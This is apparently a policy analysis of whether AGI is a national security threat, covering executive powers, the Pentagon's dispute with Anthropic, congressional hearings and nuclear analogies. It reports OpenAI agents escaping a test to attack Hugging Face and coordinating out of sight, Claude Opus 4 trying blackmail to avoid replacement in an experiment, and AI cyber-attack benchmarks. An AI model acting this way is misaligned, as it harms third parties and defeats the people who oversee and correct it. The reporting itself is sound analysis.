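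Courts have not settled whether the major questions doctrine applies to security powers. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs. Three justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, while the other three used ordinary statutory interpretation. The dissenters thought the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. Although the president had declared an emergency and identified a foreign threat, the Court decided for itself what the statute allowed.

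A reporting rule like Biden's would be more likely to survive a legal challenge than a licensing system. Congress plainly gave the president power to collect information, so the dispute would be about how much he can collect and for how long.

### Code as speech

Any rule against publishing AI software also has to satisfy the First Amendment. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it. The government treated strong encryption as a weapon and told him he needed an export license. He sued, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one in his favor in *Bernstein v. United States*. The panel reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, so the license requirement was a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before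 it happens. It also found that the requirement gave officials too much discretion.

*Bernstein* is well known but has limited weight as a precedent, because the full appeals court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government then relaxed its encryption rules in 2000, and the case ended without a new appeals ruling.

The panel's reasoning also applies more strongly to some parts of AI than others. The panel limited its decision to source code, which people can read. People can't read model weights in that way and download them mainly to run the model, so a court could reasonably treat weights more like a machine than an essay. Research papers and training code are closer to what Bernstein wanted to publish, so a licensing requirement for them would be harder to defend in court.

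### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best recent test of judicial deference is a contract dispute. Two courts judged much the same conduct under the two procurement statutes and reached opposite results.

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists the undisputed facts. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall it asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

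On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree and said he would otherwise declare it a supply chain risk, which would treat it as a danger to the military. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to declare it essential to national security and make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. Hegseth signed the formal exclusion on March 3. The next morning, the under secretary whose memo had justified the exclusion told Anthropic's chief executive by email that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

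According to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two separate statutes. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on August 27. She read Section 3252, which refers to an "adversary", as aimed at covert sabotage, not at a supplier openly insisting on contract terms. The government did not rebut evidence that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down Claude once the Pentagon had deployed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose inner workings are opaque, and that Hegseth had no statutory basis for banning contractors from all business with the company. Lin also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its own AI supplier.

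Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute replied in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer had also filed a brief supporting the government in the other case.

That case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend the exclusion while it considered the matter. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains vital technology during a conflict. On September 25, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas and one colleague upheld the exclusion under the 2018 act.

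Katsas read "manipulate" to include training a model to refuse certain tasks. The act's definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The majority had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, because Section 3252 is worded differently. It also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential.

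Wording explains much of the difference between the rulings, and the D.C. Circuit's deference to the government explains some of the rest. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and resolved unclear language in the government's favor because national security was involved. In 2024, the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring in ordinary cases to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

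The majority accepted fairly thin evidence. It included Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency, apparently the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to Lin's order, they were using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The majority also cited a disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Lin's order records that before the exclusion, Anthropic's chief executive told the Pentagon the company did not object to that use.

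Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, she thought Congress had meant the act for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Frazier (2026) similarly criticizes the majority in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The objection matters beyond Anthropic because other developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Under the majority's reading, the Pentagon could treat a safeguard against helping with weapons as a supply chain risk if it interfered with military work.

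Both rulings stood in late November. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defense contractors to treat the exclusion under the 2018 act as still in force. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

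Even if the September ruling survives, it covers only what the Pentagon buys and what its contractors use in their work for it. Anthropic can still train Claude and sell it to everyone else. A president could use the ruling to pressure AGI developers that depend on defense contracts, but not to stop a training run.

The TikTok case suggests that a president who wanted to require licenses for training AGI would probably need Congress to pass a law. Judges blocked Trump's 2020 ban on TikTok because it exceeded his emergency powers. In 2024, Congress passed a law requiring the app's Chinese owner to sell it or see it banned, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld that law.

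## The three dangers lawmakers call national security threats

Before Congress can write a law on AGI, its members have to decide what the law should prevent. Those who call AI a national security issue may have any of three dangers in mind:

- A rival state, in practice China, builds more capable AI than the United States.
- Terrorists or hostile states misuse AI to carry out cyberattacks or make CBRN weapons.
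- People lose control of an AI system, which then acts against their intent.

People who mainly fear China usually want American companies to move faster, while those who fear loss of control may want them to stop. Politicians still often group these dangers together. When Schumer demanded a classified briefing for all senators on September 14, 2026, he asked about tests of frontier models, Chinese access to advanced chips and AI-enabled attacks on American infrastructure, The Straits Times reported.

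### The June 2025 hearing

All three dangers came up at a House hearing on competition with China on June 25, 2025. The official transcript is the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). The committee's chair, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, began with the rivalry with China, saying the future balance of power might depend on who leads in AI.

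Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of machines. He said those machines were a form of AGI, which he defined as AI that "meets or exceeds human capabilities and can take action without human intervention". He then said China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI, "which will inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us at every turn". He could have meant that China would do this or that AGI would. Reaching AGI first would make the United States safer if he meant China, but might not help if he meant AGI. He also said no one should release American or Chinese AI until they know it is safe.

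Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now works for the advocacy group AI Policy Network, said the United States was in one race with China for commercial and military advantage and in another toward superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time". He asked Congress for a classified program to test whether people could lose control of models or use them as weapons. He would also consider a narrow dialogue with China if uncontrollable systems seemed imminent.

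Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said AI was as much a proliferation problem as a contest between great powers, because people can misuse it and it can do things its creators never intended. He wanted tighter controls on chips going to China, more federal testing of models and faster adoption of AI by US agencies.

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about automated AI research, which could lead to recursive self-improvement. He understood that AI systems would soon write their own rules, sometimes in ways people can't control, but he wanted to know how the United States could use this ability while keeping it from China. Clark replied that intelligence agencies should find out whether Chinese systems can do AI research. He added that American developers had to fix safety problems first, since no one would want a model that occasionally resorts to blackmail designing its own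 successor.

Moran also asked what red line China must not cross. Beall said "the very clear red line in which the danger starts" was the point where an AGI-level system can build its successors. He wanted the government to test systems at that point, and his reasons apply to American systems as much as Chinese ones. Moran agreed and concluded that the United States had to win the race.

Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether China or Russia could lose control of their own systems, with consequences for everyone else. She also asked whether any country's loss of control, including America's, could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Of the lawmakers' questions, hers fit the idea of a race least well. Her time had run out, so she asked for written answers, and none of the witnesses replied at the hearing.

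### A rival state gets ahead

Many lawmakers in both parties fear a Chinese lead. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, told the hearing that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century and set the rules for everyone else. Cruz said on his podcast in June 2026 that the winning country's values "will suffuse AI" and that a Chinese victory would therefore spread surveillance and propaganda, according to Townhall's *Ted Cruz* (2026).

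Their argument has four steps:

1. The most capable AI will bring great military and economic power.
2. The country that gets it first will keep the advantage.
3. China is close behind and will not hold back.
4. The United States should therefore move as fast as it can and deny China what it needs to catch up.

The policies that follow are limits on chip exports, more electricity for data centers and few restrictions on American developers. Moolenaar's Chip Security Act, for example, would require a way to verify where advanced chips are after they are sold. He and Krishnamoorthi also introduced a bill to keep Chinese and Russian models out of the federal government.

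The evidence that China is close behind is fairly good, though it varies by measure. Cruz said in September 2026 that most technology leaders put the American lead at about six months, according to El Destape's *Un senador de Texas habló sobre los peligros de la IA*. Clark told the 2025 hearing that China was still several years behind in making the most advanced chips. Beall cited an estimate that smugglers had taken about 100,000 advanced chips into China the year before. China is ahead in electricity. It added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, compared with just over 50 in the United States, according to Torres's figures.

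The claim that the first country will keep its advantage is weaker. Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defense research center, told the hearing that China is a "fast follower" that adopts and improves other countries' inventions. If he is right, an American lead might not last long. It could last if AI systems took over AI research and a six-month lead kept growing. But Beall called that development a red line, so the best argument for racing depends on the process that most worries people who fear loss of control.

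A country can also be dangerous without winning the race. Mahnken worried that Chinese commanders might put too much faith in AI and start a war they could not win.

The Trump administration has not always acted as though staying ahead of China were its top priority. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by then.

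### Terrorists or hostile states misuse AI

The clearest proposal aimed only at misuse is a 2024 framework from Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed, and independent Angus King. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Reed's office, calls it the first framework in Congress to deal only with the extreme risks of advanced AI. An agency or coordinating body would oversee the hardware, development and deployment of the largest models, and developers would have to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats.

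One argument for treating AI as a national security threat is that making a weapon takes knowledge few people have, and a model that supplies it could let a small group do what once needed a government laboratory. Developers should therefore test for dangerous skills, train models to refuse dangerous requests and protect the model weights from theft. Clark said Anthropic had found that careful testing and control can reduce the risk, but that Chinese models such as DeepSeek's pose the same risks without these protections.

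Researchers can partly measure how much AI helps a would-be attacker. The best direct test in biology is a randomized trial by the research group Active Site, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025, the group assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of the time. Participants carried out harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, the trial's main outcome, compared with five of the 76 in the internet-only group (6.6 percent).

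The trial does not support the claim that mid-2025 models could turn novices into virus makers. But only nine people finished, so the researchers could have missed a smaller effect. In the cell culture task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a gap just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62 (a large help). The trial also provides little evidence about whether AI could help a trained biologist with one difficult step, and the models it tested are now more than a year old.

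The evidence on hacking is more worrying. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, by the institute's estimate. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports how far models got with a limit of 10 million tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Models got further when the researchers raised the limit. In April 2026 the institute reported that another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts.

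The simulated network was easier to attack than a well-run company's, because no one was defending it and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Still, in less than two years, models went from completing the opening steps of an attack to completing a whole one. If the misuse argument rests on one kind of weapon for now, it should be cyberweapons.

### What the 2024 framework leaves out

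In their announcement, the four senators attributed the danger only to people and states, namely foreign adversaries, terrorists and "less sophisticated bad actors". King said the framework would keep bad actors from misusing AI. Romney spoke more broadly of risks to "our humanity at large", but the safeguards did not cover risks that broad.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any enemy telling them to attack another company. Neither training the models to refuse criminals' requests nor guarding their weights against spies would have prevented the attack. The framework covered development as well as deployment, so a regulator might have been watching. But a regulator looking for misuse would mainly have asked how well the models could hack, which OpenAI was already testing when the agents escaped.

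Adding loss of control to the framework would have required different safeguards. Developers would have had to contain models during tests, watch for attempts by the models to deceive their operators, and be able to shut down every copy. They might also have had to limit how far AI systems design their successors. Several of these safeguards would have applied inside the company, months before a customer or a terrorist could get access to the model.

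The senators had a reasonable case for a narrow scope in 2024. Biological and cyber threats are easier to describe and test for, and members who dismiss rogue AI as science fiction can still vote for a bill aimed at terrorists. Some work on misuse also applies to rogue AI, since a model that can take over a network on a criminal's orders could also do it without orders. But a law that covers only misuse would now miss the kind of incident that drew Congress's attention to AI.

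### People lose control of AI

Only a minority in Congress used to worry that developers might lose control of AI. By the fall of 2026, prominent members of both parties shared that concern. In a September letter seeking a vote on their testing bill, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed lingering doubts about the damage agents could do (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The AI Kill Switch Act, from Nathaniel Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would require developers to build a kill switch into powerful frontier models (Roll Call, 2026, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*).

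Their argument starts with how developers make AI. Beall told the 2025 hearing that AI systems are "grown" more than built, so engineers can't predict what one will do by inspecting it. As agents become faster and more numerous, people can check less of their work. If the agents also do AI research, a flaw in one model could pass to its successors before anyone finds it. Depending on how likely lawmakers think this is, they could favor compulsory testing, a shutdown mechanism, a pause, a ban or a treaty.

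In 2025 the evidence came mostly from experiments. Clark described one in which Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails implying that the company was about to replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs the model tried to blackmail the executive. Clark said models from every major laboratory had behaved similarly, but he stressed that the researchers had created extreme conditions and that no one had seen such behavior in the real world. When Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should be worried, Clark said no, because American companies study these problems and publish the results.

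That answer looks weaker after 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, and Anthropic reported a similar scare. According to the Singaporean news outlet CNA, Blumenthal asked OpenAI about reports that its agents had also used public websites to communicate and coordinate. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, told a Senate hearing on September 30 that agents could now complete tasks that take human experts days. He warned that agents do so much, so quickly, that people often cannot supervise them in detail and companies use AI to monitor AI (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

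These incidents are good evidence that agents can get around controls, deceive their operators and do damage before anyone stops them, but much weaker evidence that people could lose control permanently. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI eventually shut it down. Concluding that agents threaten humanity requires further assumptions about how quickly models will improve and whether safeguards will keep up.

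Amodei wrote in September that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Amodei runs an AI company, and Trump questioned the motives of executives who ask for regulation of their own industry. Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang, who agrees with Trump, calls the risks overblown, but his company would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed. Both executives have a financial stake in the debate, which doesn't settle which of them is right.

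### Where leading politicians stood in September 2026

Trump accepted the danger from China but rejected the danger of losing control of AI. On September 14 he called AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a "HOAX", and said only China was happy about the campaign against AI. In an interview a few days earlier, he said the government would always have something to stop a dangerous robot, according to El Destape. Moran and Lieu want to require something close to that by law. Without such a law, Trump is relying on companies to have built a working switch.

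Speaker Johnson also thought the warnings about human extinction were overstated. He told reporters that companies "can self-police", and that the country would lose its edge to China if Congress imposed a moratorium. On CNN he said that losing the race because of rushed regulation would be "a threat to every single American". He used the language of national security to argue against safety rules.

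Cruz expected that some AI would be dangerous whoever built it. "I'd rather they be American killer robots and not Chinese killer robots," he said, as quoted by Nellis (2026) in *I'd Rather We Not Build Killer Robots At All*. He argued that if Washington shut down the industry, China would catch up in six months and then pull ahead, leaving Americans without the tools to defend themselves. He is less close to Trump than the remark suggests. He also called for balance, was working with Klobuchar on a bill about catastrophic risks, and told reporters in November that he hoped the parties would find common ground on the subject, according to WFTV. His argument counts against a shutdown, but we can't infer much from it about testing, which he may support.

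Hawley is harder to classify. His testing bill covers loss of control, and he chaired the September 30 hearing, titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Yet he said there that he did not know whether AI threatened human existence, and he treated agents as ordinary products. He argued that a company should pay for the damage if it recklessly makes an agent that crashes a hospital's emergency room. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he also opposed an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Without one, they would find it harder to agree on a slower pace, as Amodei wants.

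By October 1, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, with civil and criminal penalties, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. Such a law doesn't require anyone to decide whether AI is a national security threat. But it would apply mostly after the harm was done, which is little use if the harm is as large as Amodei fears.

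Blumenthal shares Hawley's interest in testing but puts more weight on regulation. In a joint letter, they told congressional leaders that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." At the September 30 hearing, Blumenthal dismissed a voluntary White House safety pledge that the administration called "morally binding" because companies could decide to stop following it.

Sanders went furthest. He argued that developers admit they do not fully understand the technology and that it is escaping their control, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI*. His bill with Casar would ban superintelligence and require federal approval before a company could deploy an advanced system, the Associated Press reported. Sanders also wanted Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping to negotiate an AI treaty. Casar rejected the race, saying "No one can win the AI arms race" in Common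 Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026).

Party affiliation explains only some of these differences. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator from North Carolina, disputed Trump's claim of a hoax but still wanted industry to take the lead. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session on AI that Johnson did not want. Democrats disagree over whether to test frontier models or to pause them.

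### How the dangers conflict

Developing AI faster helps a country compete with a rival but raises the risk of losing control of the technology. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, told witnesses in 2025 that safety and speed seemed to be "conflicting values". Clark disagreed. He compared AI to cars, which sell better because they have airbags and seat belts, and said companies had not yet seen a trade-off. Mahnken answered "Absolutely" when asked whether too much emphasis on safety could slow the country down.

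Clark's comparison works best when the customer bears the risk. People pay for airbags because they will be in the car. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its test, and OpenAI's customers were not the victims. A company can therefore underinvest in this kind of safety without losing sales, which is a good argument for Hawley's liability rules or for regulation.

The seriousness of the conflict depends on the policy. Cruz's argument is strong against a six-month pause but weak against a six-week test before each release. If the American lead is six months and China keeps its pace, the pause would use up the whole lead. The test would delay each release by about a quarter of the lead, and the overall delay would be smaller if the company kept developing its next model during the test.

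Beall pointed out that relative speed is what matters in a race. The United States could slow down somewhat and still stay ahead if it also slowed China, for instance by enforcing chip controls. Lawmakers who fear China and lawmakers who fear losing control of AI can both support chip controls. But they may expect to use the extra time differently, the first group to extend the lead and the second to make models safer.

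Efforts to prevent misuse can also conflict with keeping control of AI. To learn whether a model could help a criminal hack a bank, testers have to let it try, often with its safeguards reduced. The Hugging Face attack began with such a test. Similarly, Clark wanted intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster so they could respond to new threats, but every new use gives an unreliable model more access to sensitive systems.

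Supporters of the race reply that safety rules depend on American leadership. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, told the 2025 hearing that it would be hard "to regulate from behind". He wanted an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions, but thought the United States had to be winning to get one. Mahnken said the country should lead its allies toward democratic rules, though he thought any agreement with China was still far off. A country in second place has little influence over how the leader builds its models, and its own companies will find it harder to stop and fix a problem.

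This is a good reason to want a lead, but only if someone uses part of the lead for testing, negotiation or a slower release. Speaker Johnson and Trump cite the race as a reason not to require this. If any delay counts as losing, there is never a time for safety rules. Casar answered that adopting guardrails now is the best way to show that the United States is serious about a deal. Altman, whose company is in the race, wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and asked the government to help with international coordination.

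An American lead does even less to address Tokuda's concern. A safe American model might help the United States defend itself, but it would not stop a Chinese laboratory from losing control of its own model. Faster American development could make such an accident more likely if Chinese developers are hurrying to close a six-month gap.

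## What lawmakers mean when they compare AI with nuclear weapons

Some members of Congress compare AI with nuclear weapons because they fear a disaster that no country could contain. Others do it because they want the United States to build the most powerful AI before China does. Their comparisons are of five kinds:

- Scale of harm: AI could kill as many people as nuclear weapons, or more.
- The race to build first: the country that gets the most powerful AI will gain an advantage like the one the bomb gave the United States in 1945.
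- Spread to enemies: hostile states or terrorists could get dangerous AI, as some states got nuclear technology.
- Licensing of a hazardous industry: AI developers, like the owners of nuclear reactors, should need a license.
- Arms control between rivals: the United States and China should agree on limits, as the United States and the Soviet Union did.

### How an argument from analogy works

One argument for licensing AI models draws an analogy with the familiar case of nuclear reactors. A reactor can hurt people who live far from it, and Congress requires its owner to have a license. By the same reasoning, Congress should require a license for an AI model because it can also hurt people who never use it.

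The comparison justifies applying a nuclear policy to AI only if AI shares the feature that made the policy sensible for nuclear technology. Reactors and AI data centers both have thick cables running into them, but that isn't why governments license reactors. The argument can also fail because of a relevant difference. If inspectors can judge whether a reactor is safe but not whether a model is, a license for the model may be of little use.

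Long lists of similarities and differences therefore settle less than they seem to. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, for example, Makrehchi (2025) argues that AI resembles nuclear technology in its consequences, not its physics. Physical differences, such as the fact that software isn't radioactive, don't rebut that argument. A better objection, which Makrehchi also stresses, is that AI spreads much faster and more cheaply than nuclear technology.

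### A selection of statements

The table is a selection that favors explicit comparisons from transcripts and official statements, so it can't show how common such comparisons are in Congress. It includes two witnesses because none of the selected lawmakers made a clear comparison with nuclear arms control.

| Speaker | Party | Date | Kind of comparison | Policy the speaker favored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
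| Josh Hawley | Republican | May 2023 | Scale of harm | Lawsuits instead of a new agency |
| Lindsey Graham | Republican | May 2023 | Hazardous industry | An agency that can grant and revoke licenses |
| Peter Welch | Democrat | May 2023 | Hazardous industry | Licenses and independent testing |
| Chris Coons | Democrat | May 2023 | Spread | An international scientific body |
| Sam Altman | Witness | May 2023 | Arms control | International standards, with the United States leading |
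| US-China commission | Bipartisan panel | November 2024 | Race | A government-funded AGI program |
| Mark Beall | Witness | June 2025 | Arms control | Narrow talks with China about superintelligence |
| John Moolenaar | Republican | June 2025 | Spread | Chip tracking, and frontier training only in the United States |
| Tim Sheehy | Republican | 2026 | Race | Incentives for innovation and spending on infrastructure |
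| Bernie Sanders | Independent | September 2026 | Scale of harm | A ban on superintelligence, prison terms and international agreements |
| Ro Khanna | Democrat | September 2026 | Hazardous industry | A federal AI agency |

### Licensing and the 2023 Senate hearing

On May 16, 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on rules for AI. In his opening statement, Senator Josh Hawley asked whether AI would be like the printing press, which spread knowledge and liberty, or like the atom bomb, whose consequences "continue to haunt us to this day" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). He said nobody in the room knew, because the answer depended on what Americans did next.

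Graham, a South Carolina Republican, took up Hawley's example but separated the bomb from nuclear power, which he thought could help with climate change. He said nobody can simply build a nuclear plant, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues the licenses and controls how companies build them. He wanted an AI agency that could grant and revoke licenses. Welch, a Vermont Democrat, made the same comparison near the end of the hearing, and Altman called it "a great analogy".

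This comparison requires a product that can hurt outsiders, even if it isn't a weapon, and a regulator who can tell beforehand whether the product is safe enough. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that AI meets the first condition. The second is harder to meet. Altman suggested testing whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet, but Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who also testified, said developers don't know how to build a system that understands the full breadth of harm. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, said she couldn't imagine a licensing scheme for something so vast. Altman replied that current models didn't need one and that he had AGI in mind.

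The senators and witnesses discussed several models besides nuclear power. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, talked about the agencies that regulate cars, Welch about railroads and Wall Street, and Marcus about the Food and Drug Administration's review of new drugs. Pillsbury, a law firm, listed Booker, Welch, Graham and Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, as supporters of a federal AI agency. The case for licensing doesn't depend on the comparison with reactors, since drug regulation supports it about as well.

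Others at the hearing were doubtful. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with stricter rules for riskier ones, and saw no need for a new agency. Durbin set the nuclear examples aside because the US government had been involved in nuclear research "from day one", whereas AI was being developed by companies and crossed national borders. Blumenthal warned that companies would "run circles around" an agency without money and scientific expertise, and he named the International Atomic Energy Agency as one of the regulators with past failures.

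Hawley raised a different objection, that companies usually end up controlling the agencies that are supposed to watch them. He proposed letting injured people sue AI developers. That preference doesn't follow from nuclear history. Since 1957 Congress has limited the nuclear industry's liability for accidents, partly because companies were unwilling to build reactors without a limit.

In September 2026, Khanna revived Graham's and Welch's argument by calling for an AI agency like those for nuclear energy and airplanes. He could support such an agency without treating AI as a weapon or putting the Pentagon in charge of it.

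### The race to build first

The most ambitious proposal in the table came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, whose members are appointed by both parties' leaders in Congress. In November 2024 it recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the defense secretary would give AI supplies the highest priority rating in defense procurement.

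Sheehy, a Montana senator, uses the comparison more loosely. He told Townhall that the United States had led the world from "the race for nuclear capability to the space race" by encouraging innovation and investing in infrastructure (Townhall's *It's an Underreported Story, But Also a Glaring National Security Issue*). He wants the same approach to AI. His description fits the space race better than the Manhattan Project, in which the Army directed the work, chose the sites and decided who could know about them.

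The Manhattan Project is a good model for AGI only if government money is what AGI development lacks, there is a recognizable finish line, and the winner keeps a useful advantage.

It is doubtful that building AGI requires a federal program like the Manhattan Project. No company in 1942 would have built an atomic bomb by itself, but several companies are already trying to build AGI. Federal support could still matter if electricity or chips ran short, or if the government wanted a model under its own control.

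An AGI project may also lack a clear end point. The Manhattan Project's scientists knew they had succeeded when their device exploded in the New Mexico desert in July 1945. Without an agreed test for AGI, officials could declare success too early or keep spending for years.

The bomb also gave the United States a monopoly for only four years. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, expects a lead in AI to last longer. He said a country that gets ahead will keep getting further ahead "because AI works to improve other AI" (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026)). If he is right, winning matters more than it did in 1945, though AI that builds its own successors was also Beall's red line.

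### Spread to enemies

Coons, a Delaware Democrat, told the 2023 hearing that he was "concerned about proliferation and nonproliferation". He suggested an international body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which gives governments a shared account of the science even when they disagree about what to do. Such a body could help countries agree on how dangerous AI is, but it would not stop anyone from getting the technology.

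Moolenaar made a more specific comparison in a letter to the Commerce Department. On June 27, 2025, two days after its hearing on AI, his committee, the House Select Committee on the CCP, announced the letter in *The U.S. Must Win the AI Race* (2025). He warned that China might share powerful AI with others and cited A. Q. Khan's network as a precedent. Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear program, used the network to sell equipment and designs for enriching uranium to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Moolenaar added that capable AI might soon let terrorists make biological weapons without highly trained experts.

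He proposed eight measures, including the location checks in his Chip Security Act. At most 49 percent of advanced US computing capacity could be abroad, and at most 10 percent in countries that are not treaty allies. Developers would have to train all frontier models inside the United States, because he considers the models' weights the part of an AI system easiest to turn into a weapon.

The comparison with Khan holds only if a supplier could pass on a dangerous capability and there is a practical way to stop it. The danger could be greater with AI in one respect, because someone who receives model weights gets a finished product, while Khan's customers still had to build and run an enrichment plant. Libya gave up before it had a working one. But most of Moolenaar's measures are meant to keep American technology out of Chinese hands. They would slow Chinese developers but not stop them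 from sharing models they had already trained.

Moolenaar also wrote that the biological risks were "no longer hypothetical". Active Site's trial with novices that same summer gives little support to this.

### The January 2026 House hearing

On January 14, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party". Much of it was about the Trump administration's decision to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a powerful AI chip. Medill on the Hill, a student news service at Northwestern University, reported that Democrats and Republicans repeatedly drew parallels with the Cold War and nuclear competition. The only lawmaker it quotes, Mast, mentioned nuclear weapons as something AI could help a country modernize, rather than as a comparison for AI.

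In his opening remarks, Mast compared advanced chips with missiles and fighter jets. Congress already reviews sales of those weapons to other countries, and he wanted it to review chip sales the same way. New Kerala's *US Lawmakers* reported that members of both parties supported oversight similar to that for arms exports. Later that month the committee advanced Mast's bill, the AI Overwatch Act. According to W.Media's *The House Foreign Affairs Committee advances the AI Overwatch Act* (2026), it would restrict adversary militaries' access to AI chips and encourage allies to rely mainly on American AI.

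Selling jets is a much better model for this policy than nuclear nonproliferation. The United States sells jets to its friends and refuses them to its enemies, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids it to give nuclear weapons to anyone, including its closest allies. Mast wants American AI to spread among allies, so a rule like the treaty's would not serve his aim. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, similarly argues against giving an enemy one's best weapons. His bill would require sellers to offer advanced chips to American companies before exporting them to countries under an arms embargo (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

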